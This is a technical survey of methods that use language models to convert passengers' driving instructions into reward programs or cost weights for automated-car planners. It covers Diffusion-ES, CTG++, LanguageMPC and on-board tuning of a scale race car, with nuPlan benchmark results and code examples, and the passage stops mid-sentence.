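# Turning driving instructions into reward functions with language models and optimising them while driving

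## The objective a driving planner optimises, and how language enters it

An automated car's planner is the program that decides where the car will go over the next few seconds. It takes a map, a route and a list of nearby road users, and returns a trajectory, which is a sequence of future positions and headings for the ego vehicle (the car being controlled). Many planners score each candidate trajectory and keep the best one. The scoring rule is called a reward function if higher scores are better and a cost function if lower scores are better, and flipping the sign converts one into the other.

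Since about 2023, researchers have used large language models to change, on request, the rule a driving planner uses to score trajectories. For example, when a passenger asks the car to let a faster driver past, a language model turns the request into a few lines of reward code or a new set of weights, and the planner searches for the trajectory that now scores best, without any retraining. Nearly all the driving evidence comes from simulation. Many early results also used language models that newer ones have far surpassed, so the date and model matter when interpreting any number.

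### How a planner picks a trajectory

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, described a planner simple enough to follow step by step, PDM-Closed. It runs through this cycle:

1. Find the centre line of the lanes along the route.
2. Forecast the other road users. The forecast is crude: everyone keeps their present speed and direction for eight seconds.
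3. Propose 15 trajectories, by combining five target speeds (20% to 100% of the speed limit) with three sideways positions (on the centre line, and a metre to either side).
4. Simulate four seconds of each proposal with a model of the car's controller and motion, since a real car never follows a drawn line exactly.
5. Score the simulated drives for traffic-rule compliance, progress and comfort, and keep the winner. If even the winner would hit something within two seconds, brake hard instead.

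Each trajectory covers several seconds, but the car drives only the first part of the winning one before the cycle starts again with fresh observations. Engineers call this model predictive control (MPC). In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026), the car executes a single control action and plans again about 100 milliseconds later.

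In its plainest form the score of a trajectory τ is a weighted sum,

$$R(\tau) = w_1 f_1(\tau) + w_2 f_2(\tau) + \dots + w_n f_n(\tau),$$

where each term f measures one thing about the trajectory and each weight w sets how much that thing counts. An invented case shows how much depends on the weights. The ego vehicle is behind a slow van, and the planner has three candidates, each with marks from 0 to 1 for progress, comfort and clearance from other vehicles. The weights on comfort and clearance stay at 1.

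| Candidate | Progress | Comfort | Clearance | Score, progress weight 1 | Score, progress weight 2 | Score, progress weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the van | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | **2.2** | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Wait for a gap, then pass | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.1 | **3.0** | 10.2 |
| Force a way into a short gap | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 | **10.4** |

With equal weights, the car stays behind the van, though passing scores almost as well. Doubling the progress weight makes the car pass, even with the same road, forecast and candidates. The change happens at a progress weight of 1.2. Above 8, the planner chooses the short gap because a little extra progress then outweighs the lost clearance. A language model that turns "I'm late" into a progress weight therefore needs to choose a value between 1.2 and 8.

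Designers guard against the second switch by preventing the worst outcomes from being traded off against other terms. The cost function of Martinez-Baselga and colleagues covers lane tracking, speed, steering, control effort and collision risk. The language model may adjust the weight on small collision risks, but above a set collision probability a very large penalty applies, which the model cannot change. Other planners multiply the sum of the terms by zero after a crash. The base reward is the hand-written part of the objective. It covers collisions, lanes, progress and comfort, and applies whatever the passenger has asked for.

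### nuPlan and the closed loop

These planners are usually tested on nuPlan, which Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues built from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore (*Towards learning-based planning*, 2024). Each simulated scene starts from a recording and typically lasts 15 seconds. In an open-loop test, the recording keeps playing whatever the planner does, and the score measures how closely the planned trajectory matches the human driver's. In a closed-loop test, the planner's actions move the car, so a small error can lead to a situation that the recording never contained.

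Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners in opposite orders. Dauner and colleagues trained a small network that received only the centre line and the car's own recent motion. It had the best open-loop score of the planners they compared, 86 out of 100, but scored only 54 in closed loop, where its errors accumulated until it left the road. The Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula more than twenty years old, scored 38 in open loop and 77 in closed loop. Following an instruction while traffic responds to the car is a closed-loop task, so open-loop accuracy is poor evidence that a planner can do it.

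nuPlan's closed-loop score for one scene combines the two devices above, a weighted average and a set of multipliers:

$$\text{score} = \prod_i m_i \times \frac{5\,s_{\text{time to collision}} + 5\,s_{\text{progress}} + 4\,s_{\text{speed limit}} + 2\,s_{\text{comfort}}}{16}$$

The multipliers m drop to 0, or in some cases to one half, if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives against traffic or fails to make progress. Causing a crash with another vehicle reduces an otherwise perfect score to 0, whereas zero comfort reduces it only to 0.875. PDM-Closed reaches 92 to 93 out of 100, partly because its scoring rule closely resembles the benchmark's own.

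The score also depends on the forecast. According to *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025), PDM-Closed scores 92.84 with its constant-velocity forecast, 93.80 with perfect knowledge of what everyone else will do, and 41.07 with no forecast. Dauner and colleagues had found a much smaller drop without the forecast, from 92 to 86, so the two teams presumably removed different parts of the forecast. On interPlan, a set of 80 harder scenes, the planner scores only 46.96 even with perfect forecasts, so forecasting errors explain only part of its poor performance there.

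nuPlan can simulate other vehicles in two ways, both unrealistic. It can replay them exactly as recorded, so they ignore the ego vehicle and may drive into it, or control them with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which makes them too passive. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced IDM with more realistic learned drivers, the scores of rule-based planners fell. Rule-based planners have also lost their lead over learned ones. *CaRL* (2025) presented the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed in both replayed and IDM traffic, scoring 93.87 and 93.12.

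### Why a fixed objective fails on an unusual request

None of these scores measures whether the car follows instructions. Engineers typically tune the weights offline and keep them fixed while the car is driving, as Martinez-Baselga and colleagues note. If a passenger asks the car to change lanes and let a faster car pass, the base reward has no term for the other car getting ahead, and it penalises lost progress. Every trajectory that follows the request can then score below one that ignores it. A better optimiser does not help, because it will find the trajectory that ignores the request more reliably.

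A reward can only select among the trajectories a planner proposes. PDM-Closed, for example, cannot change lanes, because every trajectory it proposes follows the current lane. Yang, Su and colleagues (2024) point out in *Diffusion-ES* that this planner nevertheless held the best published result on nuPlan's standard test scenes, and conclude that the benchmark encourages very conservative driving. Their system pairs a reward written by a language model with a much wider search over trajectories.

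An alternative is to skip the reward and train one large model to produce a trajectory directly from camera images and words. Current evidence on how well these vision-language-action models follow instructions is discouraging. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) ran each scene twice from the same starting conditions, with two feasible but incompatible instructions, such as turning left and going straight on. In the main simulator, 93.2% of successful runs were paired with a failure under the other instruction. Mostly, the models repeated the same manoeuvre and succeeded only when it matched the instruction. In a second set of scenes, reconstructed from real roads, the model Alpamayo 1.5 had a perfect safety score but never succeeded under both instructions in a pair.

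*doPlan* (2026) found similar results with the newer Alpamayo 2.0. Even when the requested turn was imminent, adding the instruction raised the share of predictions that moved toward the requested side by only 1.3 percentage points, to 49.3%. Neither benchmark included planners that optimise a generated reward, so these results are evidence against giving the planner instructions directly, but they do not show that converting instructions into a reward works better.

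One reason to translate an instruction into a reward instead of a steering angle is that passengers describe the outcome they want, which is what a reward specifies. Reward terms can also be added together, so the planner can weigh a new request against collisions and comfort in each new situation without calling the language model again.

### Language to Rewards

Much of this argument comes from robotics, where Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, worked it out at Google DeepMind. Language models of the time knew plenty about how a dog stands or a drawer opens, but they were bad at producing motor commands. The team had the model set the parameters of a reward and left the motion to MuJoCo MPC, a program that simulates the robot's physics and optimises its movements in real time. The reward had the form

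$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big).$$

Here s is the robot's state and a is its action. Each r is the gap between a quantity and its target ψ, and n turns the gap into a penalty that is smallest when the gap is zero. For body height h, the gap is h − ψ. The engineers wrote the terms and their default weights by hand, while the language model chose the targets and could switch a term off.

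The prompt had two stages. In the first, the model filled in a template describing the motion in plain English, with blanks for numbers and choices. When asked to make a robot dog stand up on two feet, it wrote that the torso should pitch up by 90 degrees, its centre should be 0.7 metres high and both front feet should lift to 0.7 metres. In the second stage, another language model call turned this description into code, using a short list of permitted functions and one example of the format. MuJoCo MPC then controlled the robot by planning a sequence of actions, applying the current one and replanning from the robot's new state.

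The first stage mattered because a model that wrote the code directly tended to leave out steps. When the task was to open a drawer, it often wrote a reward for the drawer being open but none for bringing the hand to the handle.

The tests used GPT-4 on 17 tasks, nine for a simulated four-legged robot and eight for a simulated arm with a dexterous hand. For each task, the team generated 10 reward programs and ran each one 50 times. They mainly compared the reward method with Code-as-Policies, in which the language model writes a control program out of ready-made skills. For the four-legged robot, these skills were walking, facing a direction and setting joint angles. The reward method solved 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for Code-as-Policies. Its success rate was clearly higher on 11 of the 17 tasks and about the same on the rest.

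The 90% is best read as coverage, because the paper's summary curves count a task as solved if the best of several generated programs solves it. This is a more lenient measure than the chance that any one program works. The baseline did well on tasks close to the skills the engineers had supplied and failed on new tasks. On most tasks the optimiser succeeded almost every time once the reward was right, so translating words into rewards was the less reliable step.

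In the published conference version, Yu and colleagues report that a real robot arm succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts at picking up an apple, 7 of 10 with a Rubik's cube and 8 of 10 at opening a drawer. They first had to add a term that penalised fast and jerky movement, because the optimiser kept producing movements too violent for the hardware. The limits they list also matter for driving. The language model could only combine preset terms, and the reward could not change over time, whereas an instruction like "overtake, then move back in" needs a reward that does.

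### Planning with the reward, or training on it first

There are two ways to use a generated reward. A planner can optimise it immediately, as MuJoCo MPC did. A new request then takes effect at the next replanning step, but this optimisation takes computation at every step of the drive. Engineers can instead use the reward to train a policy, a network that maps the car's observations directly to an action, usually by trial and error in simulation. Training is slow and the request has to be known beforehand, but the finished policy needs no search on the road.

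In the planning route, "online" means that the planner searches again for the best trajectory at every step while the car is driving, without changing any network's parameters. Some papers call this "test-time optimisation". It does not require an internet connection.

Yang and colleagues use "zero-shot" in their title to mean that they trained nothing on pairs of instructions and driving. Their trajectory generator learned from recorded drives with no words attached. However, the language model's prompt contains 24 worked examples of an instruction and the program that expresses it. Language-model researchers would call this few-shot prompting, as the paper itself does. Some of the examples are close to the test instructions. For example, the prompt includes "Change to the left lane", and one test instruction is "Change lanes to the left".

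The language model runs outside the fast control loop. It runs once when the passenger says something and, in the system of Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, also when the car enters a new kind of scene. Meanwhile, the controller keeps running every 100 milliseconds with the old weights. The faster configuration of Diffusion-ES replans twice a second using the current reward program. A slow answer from the language model therefore delays the change in driving style but not the braking. However, the language model receives no information about what happens between calls. If the van ahead stops suddenly, the car's response can depend only on the forecast, the base reward and any conditions the model has already written into the reward.

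## From an instruction to a reward program

What the generated code can read and change limits how much of a passenger's instruction the reward can reflect. In Diffusion-ES, GPT-4 writes this code as a short Python program. Yang and colleagues decided beforehand which facts about the road the program can look up and which parts of the planner it can adjust.

### The interface and the prompt

The program works through ready-made calls. These are the main ones in the published examples:

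| Purpose | Calls |
|---|---|
| Find a car or lane | `get_vehicle(4)`, `get_lane(12)`, `left_lane`, `right_lane`, `current_lane` |
| Read the scene | `speed`, `is_stopped()`, `is_ahead_of()`, `distance_to()`, `speed_limit`, `get_vehicles()` |
| Change the reward | `follow_lane()`, `stop_following()`, `yield_to_vehicle()`, `stop_yielding()`, `set_ego_speed_limit()`, `unset_ego_speed_limit()` |
| Change the forecast | `adjust_constant_velocity_prediction()`, `set_velocity_ratio()` |

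The prompt, which Yang and colleagues print in full, opens with a one-sentence request for code and a template. It then gives 24 example instructions with their programs, each between one and about a dozen lines long, and ends with the new instruction. It doesn't document the function calls, so GPT-4 has to work out what `follow_lane` does from its name and the examples. The prompt also doesn't describe the scene, so GPT-4 writes the program without knowing how many cars are nearby or where they are. The program looks this up when it runs.

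For "Change to the left lane", the example program is three lines:

```python
done = self.follow_lane(self.left_lane)
while not done():
    yield
```

The first line adds a reward for getting into the left lane. Yang and colleagues call this kind of reward "dense", meaning that a trajectory gets partial credit for moving closer to the lane. If the reward were given only on arrival, a trajectory that got halfway there would score no higher than one that made no progress. The line also returns a function, `done()`, that checks whether the car has reached the lane.

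The rest of the objective is a base reward that GPT-4 does not write. It adapts PDM-Closed's scoring rule, with extra penalties for speeding and for driving too close to the car in front. The generated program only adds to this reward or adjusts it. Yang and colleagues justify this design by arguing that the basic requirements of driving, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, barely change from one scene to the next. Safety is another reason for it, because in Language to Rewards, GPT-4 tended to leave out a necessary term when it wrote the code in one go, and in a car the missing term might be the one for collisions.

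The drawback is a limited vocabulary. None of the 24 programs deals with comfort, pedestrians or traffic lights. If a passenger asks for a gentler ride because a child feels sick, the closest available call is a lower speed limit, which does not prevent hard braking below that limit. According to the paper, the generated code may also re-weight existing reward terms, but the examples mostly add terms or change limits.

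### Why the program has to remember

One of the 24 instructions is "Change lanes to the right. Then change lanes to the left." The car finishes in the lane where it began, perhaps at the same speed, but the best trajectory at the start moves right and the best trajectory at the end stays in that lane. A reward that depends only on the present scene and the candidate trajectory ranks the candidates identically in both situations, so it must be wrong in one of them. Rewarding both lanes at once doesn't solve this, because the two terms conflict.

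A more sophisticated fixed reward could check the order of events within each candidate trajectory, but Diffusion-ES plans only eight seconds ahead, and traffic can easily delay a manoeuvre for longer than that. After the car has replanned a few times, the candidates no longer include the part of the manoeuvre it has already driven.

The program therefore has to keep track of how far the car has got. Yang and colleagues do this with a generator function, a standard Python feature. An ordinary function runs to its end and then discards its variables. A generator pauses when it reaches the word `yield`, returns control to its caller, and later resumes from the same line with its variables intact. In the lane-change program above, the planner resumes the program between planning steps. If the car is still on its way, the program pauses again and the reward stays the same. When the car arrives,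 the loop ends and the program moves on to its next line, if it has one.

In symbols, the planner at step k scores a trajectory τ roughly as

$$R_k(\tau) = R_{\text{base}}(\tau, F_k) + \sum_{j \in A_k} g_j(\tau),$$

where F is the forecast of the other road users, A is the set of extra terms switched on at that moment, and each g is one such term, for example closeness to the left lane. Within a single planning step the reward is fixed, so the search needs no special machinery. Between steps the program can change A and F.

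Of the 24 example programs, 21 pause at least once. The examples also show how small differences in wording change the code. "If car 1 is not stopped yield to it" becomes a plain `if`, which the program checks once, when the passenger speaks. "If car 20 is ever stopped yield to it" becomes a loop that checks at every step until the car stops. If a language model missed the word "ever", its program would run without errors but do nothing when car 20 stopped later.

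### Overtaking, step by step

In one of the eight test tasks the ego vehicle is behind car 4, and car 21 is coming up in the lane to the right. The instruction consists of "Car 21 will slow for you. Change to the right lane", followed by "Once ahead of car 4 change to the left lane." The program below is a reconstruction in the style of the published pairs, not GPT-4's actual output:

```python
# Car 21 will slow for you.
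self.adjust_constant_velocity_prediction(self.get_vehicle(21), 0.5)

# Change to the right lane.
done = self.follow_lane(self.right_lane)
while not done():
    yield                      # pause A

# Once ahead of car 4 ...
def passed_car_4():
    return self.ego_vehicle.is_ahead_of(self.get_vehicle(4))
while not passed_car_4():
    yield                      # pause B

# ... return to the original lane.
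done = self.follow_lane(self.left_lane)
while not done():
    yield                      # pause C
```

Every piece of this appears in the prompt, so GPT-4 mainly has to pick the right ones and put them in order. The paper does not include the code inside `follow_lane`, but Yang and colleagues show a simplified program in which the corresponding call is named `add_lane_follow_reward`. Assuming `follow_lane` also adds a lane-following reward, the objective changes as follows.

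| Stage | Program waits at | Added to the base reward | Forecast for car 21 | Stage ends when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving right | pause A | closeness to the right lane | half its current speed | the car reaches the right lane |
| Passing | pause B | closeness to the right lane, presumably still on | half its current speed | the car is ahead of car 4 |
| Moving back | pause C | closeness to the left lane, presumably replacing the right | half its current speed | the car reaches the left lane |

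No term in this table rewards getting past car 4. During the passing stage, the program only waits until the ego vehicle is ahead, and the incentive to drive fast enough has to come from the base reward's progress term. If car 4 speeds up to match the ego vehicle, the program stays at pause B and the ego vehicle stays in the right lane for as long as their speeds match. A cautious passenger would probably want this, because a program that rewarded the ego vehicle for being ahead of car 4 would push it to race.

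The meaning of "left lane" also depends on when the program looks it up. At the start, the lane to the car's left is one lane further left than the passenger intends. The program reads `self.left_lane` only after pause B, when the car is in the right-hand lane and its original lane is on its left.

Some instructions are harder than overtaking for a reward without memory. A fixed rule that prefers the left lane whenever the ego vehicle is ahead of car 4, and the right lane otherwise, would also get it past. The two versions differ if car 4 draws level again while the ego vehicle is moving back to the left. The fixed rule then sends the ego vehicle right again and could make it swerve back and forth. The generator has already left its second loop and doesn't repeat the check, so it keeps rewarding the left lane, and the collision term in the base reward has to stop the ego vehicle from moving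 over until there is room.

### Sentences that change the forecast

Some sentences in an instruction, such as "Car 21 will slow for you", predict what another driver will do rather than make a request, and the program treats them as predictions. In the prompt, "Car 20 will slow down" becomes a call that multiplies the car's predicted speed by 0.5. Two more of the prompt's 24 pairs edit a forecast, both on the condition that the other car is ten metres ahead. Three of the eight test instructions contain such a prediction.

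Some invented numbers show why such a sentence can decide the manoeuvre. Suppose car 21 is 15 metres behind the gap that the ego vehicle wants and is travelling at 12 metres per second, while the ego vehicle would enter the gap at 8. The planner's forecast keeps every car at its present speed, so car 21 closes the distance at 4 metres per second and hits the ego vehicle in just under four seconds. Every trajectory that changes lane therefore scores as a crash. If car 21's predicted speed is halved to 6, the distance instead grows by 2 metres per second and reaches 31 metres after eight seconds. The same lane change now looks safe, although the weight on collisions has not changed.

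Yang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two instructions for the same scene. When the instruction is "Car 3 will slow for you. Change to the right lane now", the program halves car 3's predicted speed and adds the lane reward immediately. When the instruction is to wait until car 3 has gone ahead, the program leaves the prediction unchanged and adds the lane reward only after car 3 has passed.

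This is useful because the constant-speed forecast assumes that nobody reacts to the ego vehicle, whereas real drivers often make room for a merging car. In dense traffic, a planner with that forecast may never find a safe gap. A person can see when another driver is leaving space, and Yang and colleagues suggest that instructions can make up for imperfect forecasting in this way. But the planner then treats the person's statement as fact. The reconstructed program never checks whether car 21 is slowing, and none of the 24 examples restores a forecast after changing it.

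The factor of 0.5 also comes from the prompt, since "will slow" does not specify an amount. The examples treat the ego vehicle's speed the same way, with "slow down" halving its current speed and "slow down a lot" cutting it to a fifth. Whoever writes the examples therefore decides what these phrases mean for every later passenger.

### What the person has to supply

Seven of the eight test instructions refer to a car or a lane by number. The whole instruction for the unprotected right turn is "Change to lane 33." It does not mention turning, and it works only because the speaker knows the map's number for the lane around the corner. A passenger would say "turn right here" or "let the white van in". To use Diffusion-ES as tested, the passenger would need a screen with labels on the surrounding traffic. Otherwise, the system would need another component to match "the white van" to car 2.

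The speaker also supplies most of the tactics. In the lane-weaving task, the speaker specifies which car to pass before the first lane change, when to slow down a lot, and which car has to be a few metres ahead before the last lane change. The aim of the yielding task is to let a fast car by, but the speaker never mentions this and only tells the car to slow down, move left, and move right again once car 8 is ahead. The speaker doesn't tell the car to speed up afterwards, so a program that follows the instruction literally keeps the lower speed limit.

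Yang and colleagues reasonably describe the speaker as a human teacher, since the person still chooses the tactical plan. GPT-4 converts that plan into code, and the planner works out the steering and exact timing. Because the plan is already chosen, the translation is much easier than for a request like "I'm in a hurry", where the language model would have to decide whether to overtake.

### Writing the whole objective

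A year earlier, Zhong, Rempe and colleagues (2023) at Columbia University and NVIDIA had given GPT-4 far more freedom in *Language-Guided Traffic Simulation via Scene-Level Diffusion*. Their system, CTG++, simulates traffic for testing automated cars, and a user can ask for particular behaviour, including a crash. The trajectories come from a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible sample remains, in this case the future motion of all the moving vehicles in a scene.

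GPT-4 writes the whole loss function, another name for a cost function, for the request. When a user asks that vehicle 1 always keep 10 to 30 metres from vehicle 2, the generated code amounts to

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\max(0,\,10-d_t)+\max(0,\,d_t-30)\Big],$$

where d is the distance between the two vehicles at time t and T is the number of time steps. The loss is zero inside the range and grows steadily outside it. At each denoising step, CTG++ calculates which small change to the vehicles' accelerations and steering would improve the loss, and shifts the sample that way.

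This method needs a differentiable loss, whose slope shows how to adjust the trajectory. A yes-or-no test such as "has vehicle 1 passed vehicle 2?" has no useful slope, so GPT-4 must express every idea as a smooth enough quantity. It must also get the geometry right, including conversions between each vehicle's own coordinates and the map's. Its prompt includes two worked examples and describes six helper functions, three for coordinates and selecting a vehicle and three for lanes. Diffusion-ES only needs a score for each finished trajectory, so its programs can use ordinary `if` statements, and its engineers wrote the geometry code once.

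In ten-second simulations, Zhong and colleagues tested two loss functions written by GPT-4, one for keeping a distance between vehicles and one for causing a collision. CTG++ had an average distance violation of zero across 40 scenes, and produced the collision in all 50 scenes of a second set. In the keep-distance scenes, 17.3% of vehicles crashed or left the road, compared with 34.3% for CTG, an older traffic model that used the same loss but simulated each vehicle separately. The loss had no term for avoiding other traffic, so ordinary safe behaviour had to come from the diffusion model's training data. Diffusion-ES also has a base reward that penalises crashes.

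These figures measure how well the traffic model follows a loss. They don't measure how often GPT-4 writes a correct one, for which the paper gives only examples. One example presented as a success looks wrong. For "vehicle 1 should collide with vehicle 2", the listing computes max(0, 1 − d), where d is the distance between the vehicles. This loss is zero when they are far apart and largest when they touch, so minimising it keeps them apart. Flipping the sign would not fix it, because the loss is flat beyond one metre and cannot draw distant vehicles together. The comment above that line describes the correct rule, a penalty on distances greater than the collision radius. Since the measured runs did produce collisions, the code that ran presumably differed from the code in the appendix. GPT-3.5's version contains the same reversal, and the paper calls it correct as well.

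Zhong and colleagues also report two failures. They asked for two vehicles to move to the rightmost lane one by one and then turn right at the next intersection. The loss function GPT-4 wrote pulled both vehicles towards the lane on their right but omitted the turn, for which GPT-4 had no helper function. It also omitted "one by one", the kind of ordering that the generator programs in Diffusion-ES are designed to express.

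The other failure came on a request to cut in ahead of another vehicle. GPT-4's reward covered getting in front but not the sideways movement. Diffusion-ES also has a cut-in task, but instead of using that phrase, the person gives the steps, which are to slow down, expect car 2 to slow, and move two lanes left. Some of the narrower interface's apparent advantage may therefore come from easier instructions, and no experiment has tested both designs on the same requests.

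### Lane coordinates and a second attempt

A year later, a different group, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), took up the cut-in problem in *Controllable Traffic Simulation through LLM-Guided Hierarchical Reasoning and Refinement*. They also had the language model, now GPT-4o, write the cost function, but they simplified the geometry by using Frenet coordinates for lane-related requests. These coordinates give a vehicle's position as a distance s along the lane and an offset d to the side of it. Staying in the lane on a bend is a complicated condition in map coordinates, but in Frenet coordinates it only means keeping d near zero. To make a vehicle sway within its lane, GPT-4o used a sine function, and to make one leave the road, it wrote a cost function that kept d beyond the road's edge.

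The prompt also takes the model through a fixed series of questions. The model splits the description into single events, identifies the vehicles in each event and what each one does, and decides whether the behaviour depends on the map. If it does, the model writes code to search the lane network, for example for the rightmost lane, before it writes the cost.

Liu and colleagues checked the generated cost functions for nine descriptions, from a speed limit to driving in reverse. Their full method got all nine right, CTG++ got four, and the full method without Frenet coordinates got five. Without those coordinates, GPT-4o interpreted "cut-in" correctly but wrote the wrong function for it. Nine descriptions is a small sample, and the team presumably had cases like these in mind when they designed the questions.

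The last addition is a refinement loop. If the generated traffic does not match the description, GPT-4o receives the trajectory coordinates and the values of the cost terms, looks for the fault and rewrites the function. In one cut-in, the two vehicles collided because the term for the gap between them had no effect, and the fix was a larger safety distance. The team tested four kinds of event in 20 scenes each and judged success by looking at the resulting traffic. In the baseline, SceneDiffuser, the language model specifies target points for vehicles to reach.

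| Event | Target points | Cost function, no refinement | Cost function, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in | 45% | 65% | 85% |
| Yield | 40% | 70% | 85% |
| Drive off the road | not reported | 70% | 90% |
| Move to the rightmost lane | not reported | 75% | 95% |

Across the 80 scenes, refinement raised the number of successes from 56 to 71. If no success became a failure, it fixed 15 of the 24 failures. Liu and colleagues say refinement struggles when the model has misunderstood the scenario from the start, presumably because the model checks its work with the same misunderstanding. The loop also suits simulation better than driving, since a simulator can discard a bad scene and try again. Diffusion-ES has no such loop, so the planner optimises whatever GPT-4 wrote the first time.

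### Rewards without a written program

Some newer work keeps the reward but has a network produce the score. *DriveReward* (2026) presents a model that takes in images and text and rates driving, including how well it follows the command and whether it obeys traffic law. The team used the ratings to train driving policies by trial and error. In closed-loop tests on the Bench2Drive benchmark, a policy trained on a standard composite of driving measures reached a driving score of 55.0, and adding these two ratings raised it to 57.1. The gain is small, and the comparison does not separate the effects of the two ratings.

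In *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026) use the score in a way that is closer to Diffusion-ES. Their method, TOAD, takes an existing planner's learned scorer and searches for a trajectory that maximises the score while the car is driving, without retraining. It improved results across seven planners. However, they present it as a way to improve driving in general, not to follow a passenger's instructions.

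A learned scorer avoids the sign errors and missing terms found in generated code, and it can respond to things in the camera image that no interface call covers. But nobody can check it line by line, the way a reader of the overtaking program can notice that car 21's forecast never returns to normal. A new kind of request may also require new training data, whereas engineers could extend Diffusion-ES by adding a method and an example to the prompt.

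## Letting the model set cost weights instead of writing code

A language model can also change a planner's objective without writing code. In this narrower design, engineers write every term of the cost function beforehand, and the model only fills in a short list of numbers, mostly weights but also settings such as a target speed. Some researchers estimate such numbers from recordings of a person's own driving, as *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes. Recordings can capture a person's habitual style, but not circumstances such as running late that day.

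### LanguageMPC

*LanguageMPC* (Sha, Mu and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 a written description of the traffic every few seconds and used its answers to adjust an MPC controller. GPT-3.5 first picked likely paths for the car and the vehicles around it, and marked which of those vehicles mattered. It then suggested an acceleration and a steering angle, choosing from ranges because language models handle exact values poorly. Finally, it picked weights for the cost function from a pool the team had prepared.

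One cost term penalised the controller for departing from the suggested action, so the weight on that term determined how much the suggestion influenced the controller. In one example, GPT-3.5 suggested that the car stop and wait, and gave the term a large weight, so stopping had a lower total cost than continuing along the planned path.

The team simulated five kinds of difficult scene, including junctions, roundabouts and sudden obstacles, with 25 scenes of each. LanguageMPC crashed in 3 of the 125 scenes and failed to reach its destination in another 3. The same controller with fixed weights crashed in 13 and failed to arrive in 15. However, LanguageMPC took longer at junctions without signals, averaging 42 seconds compared with 31. The team only switched the weights and the suggested actions on and off together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the weights.

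Unlike the language models in this section's later systems, GPT-3.5 could also make the controller ignore vehicles by marking them as irrelevant. The controller left these vehicles out even when it calculated the safety cost, so if GPT-3.5 marked one by mistake, the controller would plan as though it were absent. GPT-3.5 took about 2.5 seconds to answer, or under 1.5 seconds in an emergency, when it skipped the first step.

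In the measured tests, GPT-3.5 chose how the car should drive, with no passenger requests. Such requests appear only in examples, where the car follows a slower vehicle when told to drive conservatively and overtakes it when told to drive aggressively.

### Tuning hints for a small race car

In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models*, Baumann, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from a person's request and ran the language model on the vehicle itself, a one-tenth-scale race car. The model first compares about two seconds of recent driving with the request. If they don't match, it writes a short correction, and a second call turns the correction into new controller settings. These include five cost weights, limits on speed, acceleration and cornering, and a safety margin from the edge of the track. The prompt lists each setting's name, range and default.

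By changing the limits, the model can satisfy some requests that weights alone could not. The controller's default minimum speed is 1 metre per second, so no choice of weights would make the car go backwards. For "Reverse the car!", the model set both the minimum and maximum speed to −1.

A model small enough to run on the car's computer contains little knowledge about tuning a controller. The system therefore stores short tuning hints, finds the ones most similar to the request and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. One hint is that a low cornering limit and acceleration limits near zero make the ride gentler.

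In simulation, the team made four requests: stay far from the walls, hold a given speed, drive in reverse and "Reduce jerkyness!" For each one, they measured how much the new settings reduced the error compared with the default controller. The main model was Qwen2.5-7B, which has seven billion parameters.

| Set-up | Distance from walls | Target speed | Reversing | Smoothness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
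| No hints | −14.6% | −14.4% | 70.9% | −40.4% | 0.5% |
| With hints | 8.6% | 91.7% | 67.7% | 4.8% | 43.2% |
| Hints and extra training | 37.2% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 23.2% | 52.2% |
| The same, compressed for the car | 33.4% | 85.8% | 71.3% | −3.3% | 46.8% |

The hints produced most of the gain. Even GPT-4o, a much larger model that ran in the cloud, improved from 20.2% to 46.3% with them. The extra training used 150 example answers written by GPT-4o. Compression, which stores the network's parameters less precisely, cut the average answer time on the car's computer from 30.5 seconds to 5.5 seconds.

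The averages overstate the improvement because the default controller used for comparison is not adjusted to the request. It drives forward at racing speed, so when the request is to reverse, any settings that make the car reverse remove most of the error. The compressed model did no better than the default on the request for a smoother ride, which is the closest to what a passenger might ask for. On the physical car, Baumann and colleagues showed examples but did not measure gains. The car moved away from a wall on request, and it backed out of a crash after the instruction "Drive normally!"

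A follow-up, *RobotxR1* (Boyle, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), trained a smaller model by trial and error. The model proposed settings, the simulated car drove a lap with them, and the model earned more reward the closer the driving came to the request. On reworded requests and a new track, this three-billion-parameter model averaged a 63.3% improvement, compared with 58.5% for GPT-4o. But because it wrote out its reasoning, it took about 8.3 seconds to answer when running on the car.

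The length of a model's answer can affect response time more than the model's size does. In *Before Parc Fermé*, Benfenati, Azimi and colleagues (2026) removed 20% of the parameters from the model that chooses the settings, and its response time doubled from 4.1 to 8.2 seconds because it wrote longer answers. They suggest asking it to list only the settings that need to change.

*On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (2024) describes related tests with a full-size car, a 2019 Lexus. On a test track, the car accelerated, changed lanes and turned in response to instructions ranging from direct commands to hints.

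### A cost function for driving in traffic

The small race car had the track to itself. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, applied the same idea to merging into traffic, with GPT-4o-mini choosing the numbers. Their planner uses model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which simulates many randomly varied control sequences and averages them, giving the cheapest ones the most influence. Written out in full, the cost of one simulated drive is

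$$S = \omega_t C_{\text{lane}} + \omega_s C_{\text{speed}} + \omega_{st} C_{\text{steering}} + \omega_a C_{\text{accel}} + \omega_{str} C_{\text{steer rate}} + \omega_{\text{soft}}\,P + \omega_{\text{hard}}\,\mathbb{1}[P > 0.05].$$

The first five terms penalise straying from the reference path, missing the reference speed, large steering angles, hard acceleration or braking, and rapid steering. P is the probability of hitting anyone at a given moment. The planner combines the separate probabilities for each nearby vehicle:

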